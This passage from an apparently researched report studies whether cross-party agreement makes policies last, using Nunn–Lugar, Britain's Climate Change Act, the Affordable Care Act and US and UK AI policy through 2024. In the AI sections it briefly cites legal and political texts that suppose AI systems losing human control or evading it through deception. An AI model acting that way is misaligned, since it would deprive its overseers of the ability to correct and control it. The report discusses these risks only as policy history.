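Successive governments continued the programme, with interruptions. Clinton's administration included it regularly in the defence budget. After Republicans took Congress in 1995, they trimmed its funding and stopped some uses of the money, such as housing for former Soviet officers. George W. Bush's administration reviewed the programme in 2001 and supported it more strongly after the attacks of 11 September. Obama toured weapons sites with Lugar as a senator in 2005 and later backed the work as president. Over two decades, the programme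 helped to deactivate more than 7,500 nuclear warheads, and Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up the nuclear weapons on their soil.

Russia did more than any American party to end the programme's work in Russia. It let the main agreement lapse in 2013 and stopped most of the remaining cooperation at the end of 2014. The programme continued in other countries, even after Lugar, its Republican sponsor, lost his party's 2012 primary to a challenger who attacked his willingness to work with Democrats.

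Nunn–Lugar is the best example of cross-party consensus among these cases, but it was also an easy one. It cost a tiny share of the defence budget, gave work to American contractors and imposed no rules on American companies. Its most visible backers were two senators rather than a president, which may have helped it avoid the reaction that Lee found when presidents take a position.

### Britain's Climate Change Act

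British parties reached agreement on climate law by trying to outdo each other. Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does* (2025) traces the act to a bill that two Friends of the Earth campaigners drafted in 2005. Backbenchers from Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats introduced it together. Although 412 MPs came to support the campaign, the Labour government still saw no need for a law.

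David Cameron changed that after he became Conservative leader in December 2005. He wanted to improve the party's image, and in September 2006 he published his own draft climate bill. A former aide to David Miliband, then environment secretary, remembers Miliband saying that Labour could not be the only major party against such a bill. The government announced a climate bill that November. Jill Rutter of the Institute for Government told Carbon Brief that Cameron's enthusiasm also allowed Miliband to win over Gordon Brown, the sceptical chancellor. In Nicholson's experiments, a leader's endorsement reduced support among the other side's voters, but in this case an opposition leader's endorsement of a popular cause led the governing party to back it too, perhaps because Labour would have looked weak on an issue that its own voters cared about.

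The votes were less united than people remember. When the Commons first voted on the bill in June 2008, it passed by 344 to 3, but the Labour MP Colin Challen complained in *Official Opposition And Climate Change Bill [lords]* (2008) that far less than a third of Conservative MPs had voted for it. Challen had a partisan motive, but the vote is on record. Support had grown by the final Commons vote on 28 October, when the official result was 463 to 3, according to AEF's *Climate Bill to demand that international aviation emissions are ‘taken account of’* (2008). Carbon Brief gives 465 to 5, probably because it includes the two MPs on each side who counted the votes. Its figures show 131 Conservatives in favour, about two-thirds of the party's MPs. Conservative peers were less supportive. UK Parliament's *Climate Change Bill [HL]* (2008) lists only five of them among the 190 members of the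 House of Lords who voted to accept the first of the Commons' amendments that November, with 16 against.

The act committed Britain to cutting emissions to 80 per cent below their 1990 level by 2050. Governments must also set five-year limits on emissions, called carbon budgets, 12 years ahead and show how they will meet them. An independent Climate Change Committee advises on the limits and reports on progress every year. Ministers must respond but can reject its advice. Cameron had wanted an independent body with the power to set targets, but Labour refused.

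This framework stayed in place through seven governments, according to the Oxford Smith School's *Conservative's plan to scrap net zero target puts UK climate leadership* (2025). Individual policies changed often, but businesses told the school's researchers that they valued the predictable process. In 2019 Theresa May's Conservative government raised the target to net zero, meaning no more emissions than the country removes from the air, and the Commons approved it without a recorded vote. The High Court also enforced the act, ruling in 2022 and again in 2024 that Conservative ministers' plans for meeting a carbon budget were unlawful.

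In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act. She still says that climate change is real, but her party no longer supports the act. According to the Conservative Party (2025), repeal would free ministers from legally binding targets and the "constant threat of Judicial Review", the same features that had made the act hard to ignore. The party would also abolish the Climate Change Committee.

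Contradicting itself did the party little visible harm. Claire Coutinho, as energy secretary, had written 18 months earlier of the government's "unwavering commitment" to its emissions targets, but by the 2025 party conference she was comparing the act to 1970s central planning. May called the repeal plan a "retrograde step", but as a former leader she had no power to block it. Reform UK, a party to the right of the Conservatives that was leading the polls, had already promised to abandon net zero. Competition for voters, which had drawn both main parties towards a climate law in 2006, seemed by 2025 to be driving the Conservatives away from it.

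The pledge has no legal effect while the Conservatives are in opposition, and the act remained law in 2026. Ward, writing for the London School of Economics, notes that repeal depends on the party winning a majority at an election due by August 2029. But the pledge can make the act less effective even before any repeal. The Oxford Smith School expects the uncertainty to raise the returns that investors demand, though it judged the effect small so far.

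### The Affordable Care Act

The Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law, had no such agreement behind it, and no Republican in either chamber voted for the final version in March 2010. The Republican platforms of 2012 and 2016 called for its repeal (Mayhew and Yan, *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, 2025). Ragusa and Birkhead count more than fifty symbolic votes against the law before 2017, when Republicans gained control of the presidency and both chambers. Their party's main repeal effort then failed in the Senate by 51 votes to 49, with McCain and two other Republicans voting against it.

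By then, millions of people had insurance through the law, and hospitals, insurers and state governments had built their budgets around it. Ragusa explains that this makes repeal harder than enactment. A party can adjust a new law to win votes, but repeal offers only a return to the old policy, and the people who would lose something know who they are. The law also gained support outside Congress. It offered states federal money to extend Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and several firmly Republican states accepted. By February 2024 only ten states were still refusing, according to Mayhew and Yan.

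The law survived, but Congress or the courts repealed or cut back several of its most important provisions, some before they had taken effect, and the whole law came close to being repealed or struck down more than once (Scheffler 2024). In 2017 a Republican Congress reduced the penalty for going without insurance to zero. Scheffler blames the losses partly on compromises that made the law easier to pass but harder to protect. In July 2025 another Republican Congress voted to require many adults covered by the Medicaid expansion to work or lose their coverage.

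### Testing the lesson against less famous laws

Cross-party consensus seems to help a policy last, but the Affordable Care Act has survived without it, and the Medicare law of 1988 failed despite it. The evidence comes from well-known cases, which are a poor sample. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that people think government programmes last forever because they remember Social Security and forget the ones that ended. Dangers on which rival parties never agreed are even easier to overlook.

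The sample can also mislead in the other direction. Curry and Lee, in *Non-Party Government*, examined votes on all federal laws from 1973 to 2016 and found that the coalitions behind recent laws were nearly as bipartisan as those in the 1970s. Laws passed by one party alone, like the Affordable Care Act, are unusual. Most laws that Congress later repeals will therefore have had bipartisan support, even if such support helps laws last. In an invented example, 90 of every 100 laws are bipartisan, and Congress repeals 9 of those and 2 of the other 10. Nine of the 11 repealed laws were then bipartisan, even though a bipartisan law was half as likely to be repealed. A list of broken bipartisan agreements therefore can't show how likely such agreements are to fail without a count of those that held.

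Mayhew and Yan looked for every major drive to repeal a domestic measure since 1900 and found three. Republicans led the passage of the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, which restricted trade unions, though most House Democrats also voted for it. Democrats called nine times in their platforms for repealing all or part of it, but it remains law. The Affordable Care Act, the most partisan of the three, also remains law. Only Prohibition was repealed, after less than 14 years, although it had begun without a party division and was a constitutional amendment, the strongest legal form available.

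Three fierce controversies are not enough to establish whether a law's lifespan is affected when leaders of rival parties say publicly that the same danger is real. Prohibition also had problems of its own, above all that millions of people would not obey it. The larger studies don't settle the question either, because neither recorded such statements. Berry, Burden and Howell measured how many seats each party held, and Maltzman and Shipan measured divided government and the ideological distance between the chambers. Any effect of the statements must still mostly be inferred from cases like Cameron's and McCain's.

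## AI policy before the parties took sides, 2017 to 2022

American legislators began writing AI policy before their party leaders had set positions on it. From 2017 to 2022, Democrats and Republicans often worked on it together. Very little of that work addressed extreme risk, so it provides only limited evidence about a future agreement on catastrophic risk.

### The AI caucuses in Congress

In May 2017 John Delaney, a Democrat, relaunched an AI caucus in the House of Representatives, an informal group of members interested in AI, with Pete Olson, a Republican, as co-chair. *Delaney Launches Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus for 115th Congress*, from Delaney's office, lists five other members, all Democrats. According to Nextgov's *Congressional AI Caucus Wants to Separate Fact From Fiction* (2017), the caucus had no clear legislative agenda and mainly wanted to persuade lawmakers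 that AI wasn't evil and could be useful.

That July, Elon Musk had called AI a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization". Asked about AI taking over the world in NPR's *Lawmakers Don't Gauge Artificial Intelligence By What You See In The Movies* (2017), Olson said, "That won't happen." Delaney could imagine AI drones that kill 10,000 people in 30 seconds, but expected people to have a thousand opportunities to step in first. Olson's answer counts as a denial by one member, not by the Republican Party. Both co-chairs, from different parties, played the danger down.

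Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Rob Portman, a Republican, launched the Senate AI Caucus in March 2019 with three members from each party, according to FedScoop's *Senate's new AI caucus will work toward 'responsible policy'* (2019). According to the caucus's *Artificial Intelligence Caucus* page, 15 of its bills have since become law. They cover a national research programme, rules for the government's own use of AI, and AI training for the armed forces.

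The early US laws on AI placed almost no requirements on private companies. Portman (2023), in *Written Statement of Senator Rob Portman*, recalled that they funded research and governed how federal agencies used AI, and that many passed as part of the annual defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so a short AI clause in it rarely gets a separate vote. By December 2023, Portman saw a new phase beginning, with arguments over whether to regulate AI systems further. He opposed a single regulator for all AI but accepted that the most advanced systems might need new structures to manage their risks.

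### What state legislators thought

State legislatures did write some rules for companies, so they are a better test of whether the parties could agree on regulation. In *How new issues become polarized*, Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff combined a survey of state legislators with four case studies. In December 2021 they invited 7,355 legislators to take part, and 129 offices in 44 states answered. Republicans made up 65 per cent of the sample, compared with 54 per cent of all state legislators.

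Nearly all respondents (96 per cent) wanted AI to be managed carefully, and 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating at once than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Answers to other questions ranged from near agreement to wide gaps.

| Share of state legislators who said that... | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
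| they would support a law on data privacy | 70% | 61% |
| risks outweigh benefits in personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| risks outweigh benefits in self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |
| risks outweigh benefits in automating work | 30% | 18% |
| risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% |
| risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| government should regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% |

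The parties differed most on the police, the military and the power of government, which they were arguing about long before AI. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support building up the government's AI expertise. But 45 per cent of legislators supported requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, again with no significant party difference. Of the policies in the survey, this requirement is the closest to the rules now under discussion for frontier models.

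The wide gaps are more reliable than the apparent agreement. The sample held only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference of ten or fifteen points. The response rate was about 2 per cent, so the people who answered may also have been unusually interested in AI.

### Four triggers of party conflict

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff argue that four things can turn a new issue into a party fight: how people define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue ends up in.

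Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial risk assessment tools shows how redefining a problem can help a bill win support. Courts use these tools to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The bill's Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, at first wanted to require proof that the tools were free of bias. One legislator denied that they were biased, and a spokesman for defence lawyers argued that the existing system of cash bail was the real injustice. Chaney then turned to a different complaint, that nobody could see how the tools weighed each factor. He dropped the requirement for proof and kept a requirement to make the tools' documentation public. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.

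In Illinois, support for regulating AI in hiring depended on what the bill required of employers. A 2019 law required them to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess their video interviews. It passed easily with support from both parties. In 2021 legislators proposed that employers who relied on AI alone to choose people for in-person interviews should report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. The bill contained no means of enforcement, and a Republican supporter called it "dipping our toe in the water", but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it. Some legislators thought reporting would burden small businesses too much.

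In Colorado, who testified on AI bills seems to have affected whether the bills won support from both parties. In 2021 the state considered a bill to prevent insurers' algorithms from discriminating. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it or asked for major changes, while 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. A year later, a bill to restrict facial recognition won some Republican votes, although it was stricter. Six academics supported it, and only two witnesses opposed it, both from the industry that makes the technology. In the survey, Republicans had given much more weight than Democrats to the views of private companies, but the parties were equally willing to hear academics on AI's ethical and security implications.

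Businesses sometimes support regulation. The American Bail Coalition, a trade association for companies that insure bail, was central to drafting Idaho's bill. Its members lose business when courts release people without bail, which the risk assessment tools made more likely. Republicans who listen to industry could therefore support a rule on AI because an established industry felt threatened by the technology.

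Political scientists use the term "policy subsystem" for a policy area, such as insurance or policing, and the people, habits and arguments that belong to it. A new issue gets drawn into the existing disputes of whichever subsystem it joins. AI could fit into many subsystems, so advocates could look for the one with the most favorable politics, which the study calls "subsystem shopping". Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, which kept the debate from becoming just another dispute about crime. In Idaho, a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over an algorithm the state had used in Medicaid decisions. Some legislators who had opposed the bill became interested once it seemed to be about governments relying on software they didn't understand.

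Four cases can't show which trigger matters most, because several changed at once. Colorado's two bills differed in their witnesses, in whether they covered private insurers or public agencies, and in how much of the debate was about race. The academic witnesses may have won Republicans over, or the subject may have been easier from the start. All four cases also ended in a law, so if party conflict stopped other bills from passing, the study would have left out the most severe conflict.

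### Why cooperation narrowed

Some of the early agreement was shallow. Republicans may have accepted notification rules because they were cheap and implied that using AI in hiring was acceptable, while Democrats may have accepted them as a first step towards stricter rules. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff call this a "pseudo-consensus", which breaks down when someone proposes the next step. They add that AI became tied to issues on which the parties already had fixed positions, that AI developers learned to coordinate their lobbying, and that vague risks came to seem concrete. Hayden notes in *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026) that the dispute over bias later reached national politics, when the Trump administration attacked laws such as Colorado's broader AI act as "woke".

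Voting records suggest that the parties began to divide over AI before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 1,700 individual votes from 32 roll calls on AI bills between 2019 and 2022. At first the parties split less over AI than over other subjects, but by the final year they split more. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support bills that protected consumers, while bills to promote the AI industry produced no clear party divide. With only about eight roll calls a year, a few contentious bills could have moved the average, and Parinandi and colleagues do not claim to know what caused the change. But their data include bills that failed, which partly fills the gap left by the case studies.

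A survey of local politicians points the other way, at least on the general idea of regulation. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports responses from 524 elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats, which halved the gap from 32 points to 16. This is weak evidence that the parties were converging, because the two surveys sampled different people and the difference between the parties' shifts was not significant in the full statistical analysis.

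The same officials disagreed much more about policies than about what AI would do. Their answers differed significantly by party on only two of the 17 effects they were asked to predict, quality of life and physical health, but on 13 of the 15 policies. The largest gaps were over universal basic income, corporate taxes and wage subsidies, which the parties had long disagreed about. Stricter data privacy rules had 80 per cent support and no significant party gap.

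Officials can agree that government should regulate AI without agreeing on a particular law. Legislators, however, have to vote on specific policy tools, and they often disagree about which to use. This may explain how their votes could divide while local officials seemed to converge.

### From narrow uses to catastrophe

None of these studies included a question about human extinction or losing control of AI. The closest question in Hatz and colleagues' study was whether AI would make a war between great powers more likely, and answers did not differ significantly by party. But Republicans were less supportive of regulation to ensure that AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair". So even on subjects much milder than extreme risk, the parties agreed less about regulation than about the danger.

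Extreme risk has some of the features that made early cooperation easier. It is new, it doesn't obviously belong to either party, and scientists are among those warning about it. If these features have the same effect here, leaders of both parties could acknowledge the danger without first settling their differences over race, policing or taxes. But the tools that won broad support in the states, such as telling job applicants about AI, would do little against a system that people could no longer correct. Licences, compulsory tests and limits on development are the sort of formal regulation that Republican legislators were less willing to support. The companies that would have to obey are also much better organised than the facial recognition firms were in Colorado.

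Congress passed one law in this period that deals directly with catastrophe. In June 2022 Portman and the Democrat Gary Peters introduced a bill requiring the government to assess threats to human civilisation, and one more senator from each party later cosponsored it. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) lists the abuse of AI as a possible emerging risk. The committee's press release, *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, also mentions "AI systems gone awry", which is closer to loss of control than abuse is. The committee approved the bill by voice vote, so individual senators' votes were not recorded.

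A version became law that December inside the defence bill. It requires federal agencies to assess catastrophic risks, including those from AI, prepare a strategy and rehearse it in a national exercise, according to *Global catastrophic risks law approved in the United States*. This looks like successful subsystem shopping, whether or not the bill's sponsors intended it. They listed AI with pandemics and supervolcanoes, treated it as a matter of emergency planning and placed no obligations on companies.

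A vote for a defence bill does not show that either party's leadership had acknowledged extreme risk. The law prepares officials to respond to a catastrophe but does not require AI developers to prevent one. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff found 19 state AI laws from 2019 to 2022, and none of them required this either.

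## Governments acknowledge catastrophic risk, 2023 and 2024

Between 26 October and 2 November 2023, the British prime minister acknowledged catastrophic risk from AI in a speech, the American president did so in an order, and 28 countries did so in a declaration. Britain and the United States both held national elections the following year, so their parties had to decide whether to repeat what their leaders had said.

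### Sunak's speech

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, warned in a speech at the Royal Society in London on 26 October that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that in the most unlikely but extreme cases "humanity could lose control of AI completely" (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He also quoted the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk.

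Sunak argued that leaders had a responsibility to take the danger seriously even if it was unlikely, because the consequences would be very serious and many of the biggest developers were themselves warning about it. In the same speech, he told people not to lose sleep over it and conceded that some experts thought it would never happen.

Sunak proposed that the government learn to test AI models itself, so that companies were no longer "marking their own homework". He did not propose a law. Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because the Conservatives wanted to encourage innovation and thought nobody could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. The government had already put £100 million into a taskforce, and Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute to examine new models for everything from bias to the most extreme risks. The institute would depend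 on access that the companies had given voluntarily.

This puts Sunak at step 4 of the scale because, as a party leader, he named both loss of control and extinction and said they required action. The government moved closer to step 5 in February 2024. *How might AI be regulated following the UK general election?* (2024), a review by the law firm CMS, quotes the government's reply to a public consultation as saying that every country would need legislation "once understanding of risk has matured". In the reply, the government also made a case for "targeted binding requirements" on the few organisations developing highly capable general-purpose systems. But ministers promised no bill and said they would legislate only when they were confident it was right.

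A private member's bill to create an AI authority passed the House of Lords on 10 May 2024. Sunak called an election 12 days later, and the bill died before the Commons could consider it. Its main provisions, as CMS describes them, concerned the work of existing regulators and the data used to train AI, so it would have done little about catastrophic risk even if it had become law.

### The Bletchley Declaration

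Sunak's government hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The resulting text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists 28 countries and the European Union. The countries include both the United States and China, as well as India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Kenya. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

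The declaration says the most capable models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It attributes the danger to intentional misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. It does not mention extinction, and "issues of control" is much milder than Sunak's phrase about losing control completely. A text that needed the agreement of so many governments was likely to be more cautious than one leader's speech. The declaration belongs at step 3, and a government could later cite its language in support of step 4.

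The signatories' commitments were modest compared with the risks they acknowledged, and placed no obligations on companies. The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which might differ by country. They also agreed to act together "as appropriate" and recognised the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach.

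A smaller group, which did not include China, went further on testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), leaders from ten countries and the EU joined companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in recognising that governments and developers need to work together on testing.

The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration included left-wing and right-wing governments, as well as China's one-party state. This shows that acknowledging catastrophic risk didn't require a particular ideology. It is weaker evidence of agreement between rival parties within any one country, because opposition parties did not sign the declaration.

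### The British manifestos of 2024

Britain held a general election on 4 July 2024. None of the AI pledges in the six manifestos below describes how AI could cause a catastrophe.

| Party | Wording on AI safety or risk | Rules for AI developers | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | "safe development and use of AI models" | Binding regulation of the companies with the most powerful models | 2, plus a binding rule |
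| Conservatives | Britain is "leading global work on AI safety" | None promised | 2 |
| Liberal Democrats | "ethical, inclusive new technology" | A regulatory framework across all sectors | 2 |
| Greens | A coordinated response to "future risks of AI" | A "precautionary" approach, aligned with Europe | 2 |
| SNP | AI in public services should be "open, ethical and transparent" | None promised | 2, barely |
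| Reform UK | No mention of AI | None promised | 1 |

The Conservatives had moved furthest from what their leader had said. Eight months after Sunak's speech, the party's *Clear Plan. Bold Action. Secure Future* compared AI with the steam engine and electricity. It promised to double the civil service's digital and AI expertise and to keep investing in large computing clusters, partly to support research into "safe and responsible use". It claimed credit for AI safety but did not repeat the reason for pursuing it or the February case for binding requirements.

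The smaller parties said little that bears on extreme risk. The Liberal Democrats wanted countries to agree common standards for assessing, testing and auditing AI, according to Computer Weekly's *General election 2024* (2024), and Tucker found that they were the only party to propose involving the public in deciding how society should use it. Such standards could cover dangerous models, but the pledge didn't mention such models. The Green Party would have brought Britain closer to the EU, whose AI Act was about to take effect. The "future risks" the party referred to might include loss of control, or might mean discrimination and lost jobs, which the same passage also covers. The SNP's *A Future Made in Scotland* had one sentence on AI, mostly about investment. CMS found no express reference to AI in what Reform UK called its contract.

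Labour's pledge is the hardest to place. The Labour Party's *Change* (2024) promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". No other main party proposed such a specific legal duty for developers. But the promise appears in a passage about innovation and growth, shortly after one to remove planning barriers to data centres, and the only reason given is the "safe development and use" of AI. Readers can infer that the rules were aimed at extreme risk, because that is usually what worries people about the most powerful models. But Labour didn't say so, and the pledge therefore falls short of step 5.

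The day after the election, the newsletter Transformer reported that Peter Kyle, Labour's spokesperson and soon to be technology secretary, had said Labour would put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing and make the leading labs release their safety data. A statutory footing would have given the institute, which Sunak had set up, legal protection it lacked.

CMS thought Labour's binding rules were much like the requirements the Conservative government had discussed in February. The two main parties were closer to a consensus than either manifesto suggests. A Conservative leader had described the danger but put off legislation, and Labour had promised to legislate without mentioning the danger. Neither party had put both the danger and a promise of legislation in a single document that the other could have been asked to match.

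### Biden's order and Harris's speech

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, four days after Sunak's speech. Unlike Sunak, Biden placed legal duties on companies. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

The duties fell on developers of "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security or public health. In the order's examples, a model might make it much easier for non-experts to create biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. The last example put something close to loss of control into an American legal text, although only as part of a definition.

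Companies had to tell the government if they were training or planning to train such a model, and how they were protecting it from theft. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous. Until officials set a permanent threshold, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters.

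The order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to write guidance on testing. It did not create a licence or give officials new power to stop a company from releasing a model that had done badly in its tests. The order comes close to step 5 because it put legal duties on developers in response to catastrophic misuse, but it falls short because Congress never voted on it.

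Vice President Kamala Harris made the plainest American statement in a speech in London on 1 November, as the Bletchley summit opened. She said that threats such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons "could endanger the very existence of humanity". This reaches step 4 because it describes a risk of extinction, caused by misuse. Harris then argued that discrimination, deepfakes and other existing harms could also feel existential to the people they hurt, and deserved as much attention. A Democrat could therefore agree with the whole speech and still give extreme risk a low priority.

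### The Senate's forums and frameworks

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, was the most senior figure in Congress to take up the subject. Between September and December 2023, Schumer, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young held nine closed meetings between senators and outside experts, called AI Insight Forums. One of the last was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios".

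During the forums, Schumer asked whether AI could help someone create "a deadly novel pathogen" or surpass even the smartest humans, according to *Democratic Platform Nails AI Strategy But Flubs AI Tactics* (2024), an article from the Center for AI Policy. The center, a Washington group that campaigned for binding safety laws, took this as a sign that the Democratic Party was clearly aware of catastrophic risk, but Schumer was asking about the risk, not acknowledging it. The same article quotes Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, who told TIME that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the end of humanity was too much to ignore. Beyer did acknowledge the risk outright, but he didn't have the standing to speak for the party.

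The four senators published a policy roadmap in May 2024 that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research outside defence. On catastrophic risk, they mostly asked Senate committees to consider what rules might be needed. Schumer had involved Republicans from the start, which may have avoided some of the backlash that Lee's research would predict, but the process produced no binding law on frontier models.

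A month before the roadmap, four other senators had proposed much stronger measures. Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed, and Angus King, an independent who sits with the Democrats, published a framework for "extreme AI risks". It dealt with the misuse of AI in biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Under their plan, owners of large computing clusters would check who was using them. Developers of the most powerful models would notify the government before training, build in safeguards and obtain a licence before release. The senators left open whether an existing department, a new agency or a committee of several agencies should be in charge.

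This was a detailed step 5 proposal from four senators, two from each side of the chamber, whose leaders had not adopted it. In December 2024 the group, joined by the Democrat Maggie Hassan, turned its ideas into a bill. The bill expired when that Congress ended about two weeks later, and Romney retired from the Senate at the same time.

### The American platforms and a quiet campaign

The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order", which it said hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology, and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The platform didn't mention the danger from AI, but it promised to remove the main federal measure against it. This isn't denial as defined earlier, because the platform didn't claim that AI is safe. It also tied the order's reporting rules to an existing quarrel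 over free speech and bias. AI had become a party issue in several states in the same way.

Donald Trump's own comments about AI sounded more worried than the Republican platform. In a television interview in February 2024, he suggested that AI might be the most dangerous thing out there, but the example he gave was a fake video of himself endorsing a product.

The Democratic platform, approved on 19 August, referred to AI's "promise and peril". The Center for AI Policy notes that the platform took credit for Biden's work on testing standards and promised to fund the American AI Safety Institute, which would develop guidelines for "evaluating dangerous capabilities". Its paragraphs on AI seemed to contain no means of enforcement, apart from a proposed ban on voice impersonation. The platform is at step 2 because "dangerous capabilities" hints at weapons without naming them. As in Britain,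 the governing party used weaker language in its election campaign than it had in government. The Democrats' case is odder because their candidate by then, Harris, had spoken of the end of humanity nine months earlier.

Neither presidential candidate said much about AI. It came up once in their only debate, when Harris listed it among industries in which America had to stay ahead of China, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Presidential Candidates Disappointingly Quiet on AI* (2024). The group's *Stoplight Report* (2024) checked 30 campaign websites, covering both presidential candidates and Senate candidates in battleground states or open seats. It found a clear position on AI policy on only four of them, and most of the rest did not mention AI. The group wanted to show that candidates were neglecting the subject, but the count is simple enough that this motive probably had little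 effect on the result.

Weeks later, the Center for AI Policy was more hopeful in *The Need for AI Safety Has Bipartisan Consensus at the Highest Ranks* (2024). The title was based largely on a speech by Biden to the United Nations and a social media post by Ivanka Trump recommending an essay that predicted superintelligence soon after 2027. Biden was the sitting president and spoke for his administration, but Ivanka Trump held no office, and her post did not commit any Republican to a position.

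### California's SB 1047 divides the Democrats

Democrats in California had to vote on a binding rule. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and some modified versions of those models.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year. The bill would also have allowed the state's attorney general to sue and protected employees who reported dangers.

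SB 1047's definition of critical harm included mass casualties from biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. It also included comparable harm from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime. The bill therefore reached step 5 on misuse and partly addressed loss of control.

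The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May and approved the amended version by 30 to 9 in August. In the Assembly, just under 50 of the 80 members voted for it. These totals aren't broken down by party, but Democrats held more than three-quarters of the seats in each chamber, so the bill needed broad support among them to pass.

Democrats in Washington were less keen on the bill. Eight members of Congress from California, including Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in August asking him to veto it if it passed. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". London Breed, the Democratic mayor of San Francisco, also opposed it. The Center for AI Policy later described Newsom as "the lone dissenter", although all of these Democrats had opposed the bill too.

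Lofgren argued that the bill concentrated on hypothetical dangers and neglected existing harms such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Other critics feared it would hurt open models, because anyone can download them and their developers can't shut down every copy. Several opponents represented districts in or near Silicon Valley, where the bill would affect local employers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic judged that its benefits likely outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk backed it.

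Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill selected models by cost and size, which might give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also said the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a risky setting or made critical decisions, and would have applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions.

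Newsom and Lofgren wanted the same outcome for different reasons. Lofgren doubted that the bill had chosen the right dangers, while Newsom accepted the danger and objected to how the bill selected models. A party that settled one dispute would still have the other to settle. The legislature did not override the veto, which would have required 54 votes in the Assembly, more than the bill had received there.

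### Who was bound

One test of whether an acknowledgement bound a party is what its next leader would have had to retract. When Kemi Badenoch succeeded Sunak as Conservative leader in November 2024, she inherited a manifesto that did not mention extinction or loss of control, so she could ignore his Royal Society speech without contradicting any promise to voters. Sunak did leave behind an institute with staff and a budget, which a new government would have had to decide to close.

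Labour's pledge committed the party more firmly. By convention, the House of Lords does not block bills that carry out a winning party's manifesto, so Labour won a clear mandate for binding rules along with its majority. But the pledge set no deadline. It also named no danger, so ministers who delayed could not be accused of ignoring one they had described to voters.

Biden's order bound companies and federal agencies while it lasted, but it did not commit Democrats in Congress, who never had to vote for it and ran on a platform with weaker proposals. Harris's London speech did not even commit her to raising the subject as a candidate. Newsom's case is starker, because he acknowledged the risk in the same letter in which he vetoed the bill.

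The Republican promise was the most specific AI commitment any national party made in 2024, and the easiest for voters to check. Trump kept it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

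## Reversal and dispute in the United States, January 2025 to August 2026

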